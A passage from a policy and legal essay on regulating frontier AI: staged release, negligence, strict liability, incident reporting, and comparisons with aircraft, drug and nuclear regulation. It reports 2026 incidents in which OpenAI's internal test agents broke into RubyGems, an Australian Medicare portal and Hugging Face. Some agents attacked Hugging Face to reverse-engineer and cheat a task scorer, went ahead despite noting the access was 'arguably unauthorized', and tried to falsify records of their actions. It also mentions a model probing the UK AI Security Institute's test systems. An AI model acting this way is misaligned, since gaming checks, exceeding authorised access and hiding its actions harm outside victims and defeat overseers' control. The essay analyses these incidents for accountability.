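Defenders of the comparison can reply that developers can give a model to a small group, watch what happens and expand slowly, instead of releasing it to everyone at once or keeping it back. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would sometimes add an "alpha" stage for volunteers. Mistral's preview served a similar purpose.

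Suppose a fault seriously harms one user in a million each week, and a developer needs 20 cases to recognise the pattern and then a week to fix it. (These numbers are invented.) If the developer releases the model to 500 million people, the 20 cases appear within seven hours, but the fault harms another 500 people during the week of repair. If the developer starts with 5 million people, the fault harms only 5 more during that week.

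The saving is large, but the trial takes four weeks to produce the 20 cases. A developer racing rivals may not want to wait that long.

Staged release works well for faults like this one, which are common enough to show up in a trial and limited enough that 20 cases are tolerable. Invented facts, faulty code and rude answers all qualify if the model stays on the developer's computers. Much fraud does too, because a developer that monitors its service can notice a repeated scheme and close the accounts behind it. For these harms, the comparison with software holds, and a hosted AI model may be easier to correct than a program that customers must update themselves.

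This approach works less well when users like the fault. A trial group may enjoy a chatbot that encourages delusions or dependence, in which case the usual measures of satisfaction will make the fault look like an improvement. Developers have to decide in advance to look for such harms, as OpenAI has done for flattery since the rollback.

Releasing first and fixing faults later works badly for rare disasters. If one user in a billion each week used a model to cause a catastrophe, 500 million users would cause one every two weeks on average. But a four-week trial with 5 million users would have a 98 percent chance of passing without one. That chance may be even higher if the developer chooses trustworthy testers, because they are the least likely to reveal the problem. The developer would then release the model to everyone and learn of the fault only after a catastrophe.

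## Harm caused before a product is released

A staged release starts when a developer gives a model to its first few outside users. By then the developer may have spent months using the model internally, testing it, training it further and applying it to its own work. The pressures on software makers are weak during this period because each pressure depends on a product having been sold or released.

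American product liability applies to companies that sell or otherwise supply a product, and the EU's new directive covers products that have come onto the market. Before a model is released, customers can't stop buying it, reviewers can't compare it with rival models, and the developer can't learn about its faults from users. The developer can switch the model off faster than any company could patch a program on a million computers, but only if it notices that something is wrong.

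Most software does little harm before it is released. A payroll program under test calculates the wages of invented employees, so a mistake wastes only a few hours of an engineer's time. But an AI agent chooses its own steps, and if it can reach the internet during a test, those steps may include breaking into strangers' computers. Developers also switch off some safeguards during tests to find out how dangerous a model could be, so strangers may encounter a less restrained model than any customer will.

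In May, June and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running internally attacked the systems of outside organisations.

### RubyGems in May

RubyGems is a public library of free code for the programming language Ruby. On 11 May AI agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to it. A member of its security team announced a "major malicious attack" the next day, and RubyGems stopped accepting new accounts.

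The agents tried to steal RubyGems users' secret keys, and it isn't clear whether they succeeded. Many of the packages had the more innocent purpose of collecting pages from British government websites. Those pages were already public, so the agents were probably doing ordinary research by very bad means.

RubyGems didn't learn for four months who had attacked it. On 11 September, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, attributed the attack to OpenAI's internal agents, based only on packages that anyone could download. The programmer Willison (2026) summarises their evidence in a post with the same title. Many packages had "oai" in a name or email address, and they fetched documents much as some earlier agents had on disused wikis. OpenAI had already confirmed that those earlier agents were its own.

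OpenAI began investigating a report that linked AI agents to an attack on RubyGems, according to *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also said the agents' tasks were benign.

Willison thought that either OpenAI couldn't find the attack in its own records, or it knew and didn't tell RubyGems. Reuters's reporting supports the first explanation. Two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI's employees realised their AI was responsible only after the outside researchers found it (Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026)).

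### The Australian Medicare portal in June

The Australian government publishes statistics on health spending and drug subsidies on a website called the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the system behind the website early on 19 June, Australian time. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another government institute. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that documents tabled in parliament date the breach to June, although Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the date as 18 July when he announced it.

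OpenAI told the government that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. The company found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the information "not particularly sensitive", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

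Nobody in Australia noticed the intrusion. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, while reviewing what the company described as billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI first told the government 29 days later, on 10 September, by emailing an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about it more than a week later.

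The email described a "security vulnerability" that an OpenAI model had identified. Outside researchers send similar emails to report flaws in an organisation's software, and OpenAI offered supporting evidence and a briefing, as a good researcher would. But its agent had also used the flaw to enter the system and read files. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it notified the government was unacceptable.

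### Hugging Face in July

OpenAI's agents did the most damage at Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. Some of the tasks may have had no solution, and agents that got stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

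The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials and some private data. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the models it offers to the public. In a July update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

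Hugging Face detected the attack and stopped it without OpenAI's help. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but those models' safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack code, so the staff used an open-weight model instead. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said the company had reported the attack to law enforcement and didn't know which AI model was behind it.

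OpenAI didn't know at first that it was responsible either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Two days later, one of OpenAI's security tools flagged unusual activity on the company's network. Staff connected that activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, a week after the attack peaked, and OpenAI announced the next day that it was responsible.

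The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's request. Forlini reports that they found the agents could already produce answers to their tasks and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. According to OpenAI, even this was pointless, because its version of the scorer didn't include the check the agents were trying to get past.

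| | RubyGems | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the attack | 11 May | 19 June | 11–13 July |
| What the agents obtained | Possibly users' keys | Program files and settings | Credentials, private code and some private data |
| Who first noticed it | RubyGems, within about a day | OpenAI, by 12 August | Hugging Face, within days |
| Who linked it to OpenAI | Outside researchers, in September | OpenAI, by 12 August | OpenAI, on 20 July |
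| Who made OpenAI's role public | The researchers, 11 September | The prime minister, 24 September | OpenAI, 21 July |

### Suing for negligence without a sale

A victim can sue a company for negligence without having bought anything from it, and Hugging Face would have good evidence of carelessness. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided the test could continue (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)). In early July agents overloaded an internal service until it failed. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days. OpenAI has since written that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner.

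OpenAI could reply that nothing like this had happened before. It says the leaders who handled the July failure didn't understand how the agents had been communicating. A court might reject that excuse, since the law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in their jobs. The lack of precedent is a much stronger defense for the RubyGems attack, which came about two weeks before the earliest warning in OpenAI's account. Negligence law therefore works least well for the first accident of a new kind, when nobody knows what a careful developer would have done.

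The economic loss rule is a bigger obstacle. Hugging Face rebuilt servers, replaced credentials and hired forensic specialists, and RubyGems' staff spent hours removing packages. These costs were financial, and nobody was hurt.

### Computer-misuse law and intent

Breaking into someone's computer is a crime in most countries, whether or not the intruder sells anything. The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Its best-known provision makes it an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it.

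In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released an experimental program that was supposed to spread quietly across the internet. It copied itself far faster than he expected and crashed thousands of computers. Morris argued that he hadn't meant to do any damage. In 1991 a federal appeals court upheld his conviction, holding that prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access.

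OpenAI's position is different because it didn't intend the access. It wanted its agents to attack the software in the test, and nobody told them to enter Hugging Face. A prosecutor could argue that the company knew by late June what its agents might do, but knowing that something might happen is closer to recklessness than to intent.

While planning the attack, one of the agents wrote in its reasoning, "This is arguably unauthorized," and the attack went ahead. If an employee had written that, prosecutors could have used it as evidence that the employee knew the attack might be unauthorized. American law has no settled way to treat such a statement when a model writes it, and OpenAI's staff apparently didn't read it until later.

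Australian prosecutors would face a similar problem. Albanese said an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. The usual federal offence there requires that a person intended to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised. Prosecutors can sometimes prove a company's intent by showing that its culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, but they would need evidence of such a culture at OpenAI.

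The American statute also lets victims sue for financial losses, including the cost of investigating and repairing the damage, if the losses total at least $5,000. But the victim still has to prove that the defendant broke the statute, which requires showing intent. Congress also barred civil claims under the statute for the "negligent design or manufacture" of computer hardware or software. If a court treats an AI model as software, the developer could use that exclusion against a victim whose complaint is careless training.

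The bill that Hawley and Murphy introduced in September would deal with much of this by making developers liable for reckless design. A victim could then rely on the June alert without having to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack.

### Porcaro's case for strict liability

Under strict liability, a victim would not have to prove intent or carelessness. American courts already impose it for "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting rock and handling nuclear waste, because a serious risk remains even when everyone is careful.

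In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026), who teaches law at Duke, argues that advanced AI belongs in this category. He starts from AI developers' own statements that models are getting better at breaking into computers and that safeguards will never be perfect. If the developers are right, advanced AI creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove, much as a careful blasting crew can't guarantee where every rock will land.

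Porcaro's proposal has practical advantages. A jury wouldn't have to master current research to decide what a careful developer would have done. A victim could recover full damages from either the company hosting a model or the person using it. Porcaro notes that state legislatures could adopt the proposal without waiting for Congress, because tort law is mainly state law.

The difficulty is that the doctrine centres on physical harm. In the modern version that the American Law Institute published for judges, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it meets two conditions:

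- It creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.
- It is not in common use.

Physical harm means injury to people or damage to tangible property, so stolen credentials don't qualify. Porcaro accepts that his argument is no "slam-dunk" for this reason, but he thinks courts could stretch the doctrine, especially where a cyberattack has physical effects. Weil, who also favours strict liability, acknowledges that applying it to software development would be a substantial innovation. Even a judge willing to call frontier AI abnormally dangerous might dismiss Hugging Face's claim because nothing tangible was damaged.

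The OpenAI case, which Porcaro calls a "perfect example", fits negligence at least as well. OpenAI was testing a powerful model with few safeguards and let the tests continue after several warnings. This is evidence of what can happen without enough care, but the doctrine requires a risk that remains even when a developer is careful. The RubyGems attack supports his argument better because OpenAI had less warning of it.

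Whether an activity meets the requirement about common use depends on how a court describes it. "Using AI" would fail the requirement because millions of people use AI models every day, but "testing the hacking ability of a frontier model with its safeguards reduced" would probably meet it because so few organisations do it. A narrow description would also partly address Ramakrishnan's worry that strict liability for misuse would deprive honest customers of useful tools, since a model being tested internally has no customers.

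Strict liability for accidents during testing could discourage developers from running the tests that show which safeguards a model needs, unless the law also required them to investigate their models, as Ramakrishnan proposes.

### Duties to report incidents

Victims can't sue until they know whom to sue, and they may not find out unless developers have to report what their models have done. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

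The Next Web points out that this duty applies only after a company has placed a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the model that did most of the work at Hugging Face. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before that point. Lawmakers exempted this work so that scientists could experiment without paperwork, assuming that an unreleased model would stay in the laboratory.

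Even a released model may not trigger the duty. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, played a smaller part in the Hugging Face attack. But the Act defines a serious incident by its results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

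A theft of private code and passwords doesn't clearly belong on that list. It might if the thief also took personal data, because EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right.

A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act comes closer. Signatories, including OpenAI, agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days. But the five days begin when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI took about a week to learn this in the Hugging Face case and, according to Reuters, four months in the RubyGems case.

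California's frontier AI law is unusual in addressing internal use directly. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law's duty to report individual incidents is narrower and mostly applies to incidents involving death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents did try to falsify records of their actions, so it is debatable whether OpenAI would have had to report the incident.

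Data breach laws don't fill the gap. They generally require the organisation that held the data, not the intruder, to notify people, because lawmakers had no reason to expect that an intruder would want to report the breach.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI after 15 states had told the company to preserve its documents, according to The Next Web. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic while investigating possible consumer protection violations. The investigation began that summer. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

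The agency can act even when no product is defective. Besides the broken promises that Ohm mentioned, it can act against unfair practices. The law defines a practice as unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. People whose Hugging Face accounts the agents hijacked could have done little to protect themselves from OpenAI's testing.

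RubyGems and the Australian government are harder to describe as consumers, though. The agency also has limited power to obtain money for victims, since a 2021 Supreme Court decision removed the tool it had used most often to do so. Its investigations usually end in an order about the company's future conduct, with fines if the company disobeys. The subpoenas may be more useful than the order, because the agency can use them to uncover incidents that a company has never disclosed.

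### Whether general law is enough

Ordinary companies also hurt strangers with unfinished technology. In March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Arizona struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Uber had not sold the car or its software to anyone. The company settled with members of her family within two weeks, the governor suspended its testing in the state, and the person supervising the car later pleaded guilty to endangerment. None of these responses required a special law on unreleased software.

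Defenders of the comparison can say that the Hugging Face attack is a similar case. The victim knows what happened and who was responsible, and OpenAI has published a long report that would help a plaintiff. OpenAI can also easily afford to pay for the damage, so this isn't a case of harm too large for anyone to pay for. On this view, legislatures should correct the economic loss rule and the requirement of intent, but needn't supervise how developers test their models.

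This argument is good for Hugging Face, which had a skilled security team and caught the intruders within days, but weaker for the other two victims. Australia didn't know about the break-in until OpenAI said so. RubyGems knew about its attack but might never have found the culprit if the agents had left fewer clues in public files. The culprit was easier to identify when Uber's car killed someone, because the car was still in the road when the police arrived.

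The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency that could demand evidence, also investigated Uber's crash. METR and Redwood Research saw what OpenAI agreed to provide, and OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the other two attacks, most of the warnings, and 13 May, when OpenAI's agents apparently hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site for weaknesses. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, told Reuters in September that he had found signs of this probing. He thinks OpenAI could have prevented the July attack if it had caught the probing.

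The harm so far has been modest. Hugging Face, RubyGems and the Australian government lost time, some secrets and some confidence, but a competent human criminal could have done worse to any of them. It is unclear how common such attacks are, because the few known incidents among billions of runs are only the ones that someone has found. Amodei has acknowledged that the problem isn't confined to OpenAI, and Porcaro notes that a model tried to break into the UK AI Security Institute's testing systems while the institute was evaluating it.

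After July, OpenAI quarantined the research model, delayed training runs, increased its monitoring and announced a new system for disclosing incidents, all without waiting for a court. Defenders can fairly attribute some of this to concern for its reputation. But while OpenAI's search of its records had found the Medicare breach by 12 August, it still hadn't found the RubyGems attack a month later, according to Reuters. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to require companies to publish records of what their engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did, so that victims could check the records themselves.

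## Software that needs approval before use, and comparisons with aircraft, drugs and nuclear power

Companies already have to show that some kinds of software, such as airliners' flight controls and programs that look for disease in medical images, are safe before anyone may use them. These examples show that "treat AI like software" could mean several things, though they don't refute the first premise of the software argument, which concerns general-purpose software.

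### How aircraft software is certified

An American manufacturer needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before airlines can carry passengers in a new type of aircraft, and the FAA treats the software as part of the aircraft. Most manufacturers follow DO-178C, a standard that the aviation industry's technical body RTCA published in 2011. Guidance from the European regulator, EASA, *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, describes the standard as a set of objectives, activities for meeting them, and evidence that the manufacturer has met them.

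Engineers start by asking what would happen to the aircraft if the software failed. The worse the answer, the more objectives they have to meet. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, from a company that sells testing tools, gives the numbers:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 |

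The FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) tells manufacturers to satisfy every objective for their software's level and to produce the records that prove it. At level A, engineers write down what the software must do, then trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it. They must explain or remove any code that serves no requirement. If a program reverses the engines' thrust only when the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever, the testers must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

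The records matter because nobody can test for very rare failures by flying. Rapita Systems lists a target rate for catastrophic failures of at most one in a billion, which engineers count per hour of flight. A single aircraft would take about 114,000 years to fly a billion hours. So engineers combine the known failure rates of physical parts with evidence that they wrote and checked the software carefully.

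This method works only if the engineers judge the hazard correctly. The Boeing 737 MAX had a program that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's readings. Boeing rated an unwanted activation as less than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would correct it within seconds. In 2018 and 2019, faulty readings activated the program on two flights, which crashed and killed 346 people, even though the software had met its requirements. American regulators then grounded the aircraft for 20 months while Boeing corrected it, so certification can also make repairs much slower than for ordinary software.

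### How medical software is cleared

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to review a program based mainly on what its maker intends it for. A phone app that counts steps needs no review, but a program that diagnoses disease usually does.

The riskiest medical devices need full approval, which normally requires clinical trials. Most devices of moderate risk need only "clearance", for which the maker must show that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The maker is arguing by analogy, under rules set in advance. The two devices must have the same intended use, and any technical difference must not raise a new kind of safety question.

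Some devices have no predecessor to compare with. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image. Its maker had tested it on 900 patients at ten American clinics. It detected about 87 percent of the patients who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90 percent of the others. The FDA authorised it only to detect more than mild disease in adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with the eye damage.

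The FDA evaluated IDx-DR, which relies on trained neural networks, so a regulator can evaluate a trained system without being able to read it like ordinary code. The FDA could do this because the program answers one question and specialists can check the answer. Since December 2022, Congress has let makers of such devices submit a plan describing future changes and how they will test them, and then make those changes without a new review.

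In both industries, the maker has to define what the software is for, state what could go wrong and provide evidence before anyone relies on it. The maker of a payroll program doesn't have to do any of this for a regulator.

### Security duties for ordinary software in Europe

The European Union is narrowing the gap between regulated and ordinary software. Its Cyber Resilience Act, in force since 10 December 2024, covers most hardware and software that connects to a device or network, from internet cameras to word processors. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. The main duties apply from 11 December 2027, when makers will have to assess security risks before selling a product, ship it with secure settings and no known exploitable flaws, and supply security updates, normally for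 at least five years.

Most makers will check their own products and declare that they comply, but firewalls and some other sensitive products need an outside assessor. Fines for the most serious violations can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act addresses a weakness in the market that Anderson described, which is that buyers can't tell secure software from insecure software. It would do less about frontier AI, because it mostly excludes software that runs only on its maker's servers, unless a product depends on that software. It also targets flaws that let attackers into a product, and a model without such flaws could still help someone attack a hospital. But the Act applies before release, so from December 2027, treating AI like other software in Europe will mean regulating it before release.

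### Amodei's comparison with cars, aircraft and drugs

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published three months before he called for slower development, compares frontier AI with cars, aircraft and drugs. All three are essential to a modern economy, he wrote, but can kill large numbers of people if companies design or operate them badly. He added that the most powerful AI might later look more like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon, and would then need stricter rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a comparison with banks.

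These comparisons would lead to quite different laws:

| Comparison | Main American rule | What the rule relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | The maker certifies that its cars meet federal standards, and the regulator can order a recall | Standard crash tests and owners who can return the car |
| Aircraft | The regulator certifies each type before passengers fly in it | A defined use and long records of failures |
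| Drugs | The regulator approves a drug after trials in people | A stated disease and a measurable effect |
| Banks | Examiners supervise the company continuously | Banks' need for charters and deposit insurance |
| Nuclear plants | Each plant needs a licence, constant inspection and insurance | Large sites that can't be hidden or moved |

Amodei chose the FAA as his model. He had previously favoured laws that made developers disclose their safety work, because nobody knew what form the dangers would take and detailed rules might have missed them. He changed his mind after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed how much a frontier model could threaten computer security. He now wants models above a computing threshold to undergo testing by a qualified outside body for four risks:

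- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control over AI systems
- automated research that could speed up the other three

The government could block or reverse a release if it judged any of these risks unacceptable. Amodei would limit the power to these four risks and add protections against political favouritism. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that his proposal went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. The administration had just issued an executive order that created a voluntary scheme for developers to share models with federal evaluators and ruled out mandatory licensing.

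The aircraft comparison should be tested in the same way as the software comparison. Certification makes flying safer because regulators know what an aircraft is for, have learned from a century of accidents, and can trace each requirement to the code. Frontier models meet none of these conditions. A customer may use the same model to write a poem, prepare a tax return or look for flaws in a bank's network. Investigators have had no AI catastrophe to study, and engineers can't trace a model's behaviour to a written requirement. Aviation regulators have the same difficulty with small neural networks, and EASA began work on separate guidance for machine learning in 2020.

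Amodei partly avoids the problem of undefined uses by defining the hazards instead. Testers can measure how much a model helps someone make a biological weapon without listing its other uses. If it helps a lot, the government has a good reason to stop its release. His proposal would give a regulator the FAA's power to refuse approval, but passing would be much weaker evidence of safety than it is for an aircraft, because the testers may have asked the wrong questions and would have no records like the FAA's to reassure them.

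Another drawback of the drug comparison is that drug approval is slow. Amodei writes elsewhere in his essay that drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he fears that drugs discovered with AI will overwhelm it. A frontier model would be obsolete long before such a review ended.

A power to block releases also wouldn't cover much of what developers do internally. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never meant for release, so blocking its release would not have prevented that damage. Amodei's proposal would require developers to report serious incidents promptly, but a regulator would also need some authority over testing to prevent them.

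### What nuclear power would add

American nuclear law has an unusual system for paying accident victims, in addition to the licensing that the nuclear comparison usually brings to mind. Private companies were reluctant to build reactors in the 1950s because one accident could have ruined them and insurers wouldn't cover the whole risk. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which it has since extended to 2065.

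The Act now works in layers. The operator of a large reactor must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all such reactors have to contribute, up to about $166 million for each one they own. With roughly 95 reactors in the scheme, the total comes to:

$0.5 billion + (95 × $0.166 billion) ≈ $16 billion

That total is also the cap on liability. Congress has promised to consider further compensation if the damage is greater, but victims have no guaranteed right to it. After a serious release of radiation, operators give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence. The pool also covers the reactor's suppliers, so victims needn't work out which company was to blame.

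The scheme has never had to cover a worst-case accident. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after Three Mile Island, well within the first layer of coverage. The Fukushima disaster in Japan has cost well over $100 billion, several times what the American pool could pay.

For AI, the first layer resembles the compulsory insurance that Trout recommends, and the second resembles Friedman's plan to make rival developers share the bill. Both would help victims of a medium-sized disaster if the developer responsible couldn't pay. But nuclear operators can divide the cost among 95 reactors, while there are only a few frontier developers. If six of them had to cover a $10 trillion catastrophe, each would need to pledge about $1.7 trillion.

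The liability cap also weakens the incentive to be careful, much as being unable to pay damages does. Nuclear law makes up for this with licences and constant inspection. Giving an AI developer the same cap without similar duties would weaken its incentive to be careful without making up for it.

### Koonin's case against approval before release

Steven Koonin, a physicist and former US energy official, thinks all of these comparisons mislead people about AI development. In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), he does not object to rules on how people use AI in hiring, lending or medicine. But he expects safety tests before release to fail because the risks vary too much, the uses are too flexible and the technology changes too quickly.

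He points out that the FDA approves separate products with a known chemical composition. Nuclear inspectors can look for enrichment plants and count uranium, but a company can copy a model in seconds, and a data centre that trains AI looks much like one that forecasts the weather. Even biological weapons leave more for inspectors to find, since companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. Bank examiners have power because a bank can't operate without a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, but an AI company that disliked its supervisor could move abroad or publish its model.

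He also doubts that countries would keep an agreement to restrain AI. Governments have repeatedly missed their greenhouse gas targets, and AI offers military as well as economic advantages. Giving up AI could also slow drug discovery and worsen diagnoses, whereas giving up nuclear weapons has little effect on daily life in most countries. If only democracies obeyed the rules, he argues, they would hand the lead to less accountable countries.

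Koonin's argument is strong against a plan to control AI everywhere but weaker against a national rule for frontier developers. He writes that a credit card and a cloud account are enough to develop a capable system, and gives a 70-billion-parameter model as his example. But few organisations can buy the chips that a frontier model needs, and even fewer can hide them. A frontier developer would also find it hard to leave the United States without losing investors, staff and data centres. And an American rule can be useful without restraining China, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside an American company.

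Koonin's recommendations are less hands-off than his criticism suggests. He would require developers to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to show them in confidence to a government body, though he admits that record-keeping can turn into "compliance theater". He also sees merit in letting examiners require safeguards before a problem becomes a public crisis. He and Amodei mainly disagree about whether the government should be able to stop a release. Koonin would rather spend money on protecting infrastructure and on research into how models work, so that future regulators have something better to inspect.

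### Regulating the company

In a 2025 proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan try to avoid defining a dangerous model. They would apply the law to any company that spends more than, for example, $1 billion a year on frontier AI research and development.

They explain the choice by comparing drugs with banking. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so a regulator can approve it once. A bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight by managing it badly, so regulators watch the bank. AI developers are more like banks because they keep changing their models and the systems around them.

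A rule that applies to individual models can also miss important ones. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, was better at programming than many larger models because it spent longer reasoning about each problem. It would almost certainly have fallen below the computing threshold in California's SB 1047. Regulators would also have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. If the law covers the company instead, they can ask for regular reports on everything it is building without settling that question.

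Some dangers don't depend much on any one model. An employee might sabotage the company's safety systems, a foreign government might steal a training method, or a developer might run hundreds of small models together. Company-wide rules can cover all of these, as well as internal testing, which rules about releasing models miss. Such rules could range from a duty to disclose information to inspections like those at nuclear plants. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't choose between these options, partly because they may not agree with each other.

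If dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, small companies below Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold will be able to build them. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this gap and say they have no very good answer to it. Companies might also divide their spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold, but courts already know how to deal with that, and it would be obvious in an industry with so few large firms.

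### Private regulators in exchange for protection

Ball also proposed a framework for private governance in 2025, intended to supervise developers without building a large government agency. A public commission would license several private organisations to set safety standards. A developer could choose one, submit to annual audits, and in return be protected from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing its models.

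Ball supports the protection because he expects AI to become a basic technology like electricity or the telephone. When a fraudster cheats people by phone, the victims can't sue the phone company. Ball thinks that making developers pay for every misuse of a general intelligence would be like charging them for the harms of civilisation itself. He also worries that a single badly reasoned court decision could set back the American industry. The plan is meant to replace unpredictable lawsuits over misuse with standards that developers know in advance.

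Under Ball's plan, if a customer used a certified model to attack a hospital, the hospital could sue the customer but not the developer, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Developers would remain fully liable for their own use of models. Ball's example of such use, given in April 2025, was a model that escapes from its test environment and harms strangers, so his plan would not have protected OpenAI from a claim by Hugging Face.

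Developers may choose the most lenient regulator. Ball would let the commission cancel a negligent regulator's licence, which would remove protection from lawsuits for every developer that regulator had certified. Even careful developers would then have a reason to avoid a lax regulator. But if one regulator had certified most of the frontier companies, the commission might hesitate to expose them all to lawsuits at once.

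The hospital also loses a claim that it never agreed to give up. Ball suggests milder versions, such as ending the protection at $500 million of property damage, or having courts presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise. The second version seems fairer because it rewards the developer for the audit but still lets the victim show that the audit missed something.

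Ball took much of this from *Regulatory Markets*, a 2023 paper by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their version, every company covered by the law must choose a private regulator but can switch to another. They expect competition to produce cheaper and better methods of supervision, including some that use AI. Their plan addresses the government's shortage of expertise without relying on developers to volunteer. Amodei's proposal would allow this arrangement as an alternative to a public agency.

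Europe has long used a similar system for medical devices, and its experience shows that private regulators can do this work but need checking themselves. Makers of riskier devices choose and pay a private "notified body", which governments authorise and supervise. One such body, TÜV Rheinland, certified the French company PIP, which was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. Inspectors announced their visits, and PIP hid the evidence before they arrived. The EU later required unannounced inspections and tightened supervision of notified bodies.

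### Transparency laws in California and New York

State laws have gone no further than disclosure. California's law requires large developers to publish the reports on new models described earlier, and to publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

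New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

These laws give the public more information. Customers can compare developers' published plans, and a victim's lawyer can ask why a developer didn't follow its own plan. But neither state can block a model's release, and a developer can comply by publishing an honest description of weak precautions. Amodei supported both laws before he turned to the FAA as an example for AI regulation.

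### The White House Accord

The voluntary commitment that AI executives signed in September 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, covers training as well as release, unlike many of the rules modelled on product approval. The six signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of supervision:

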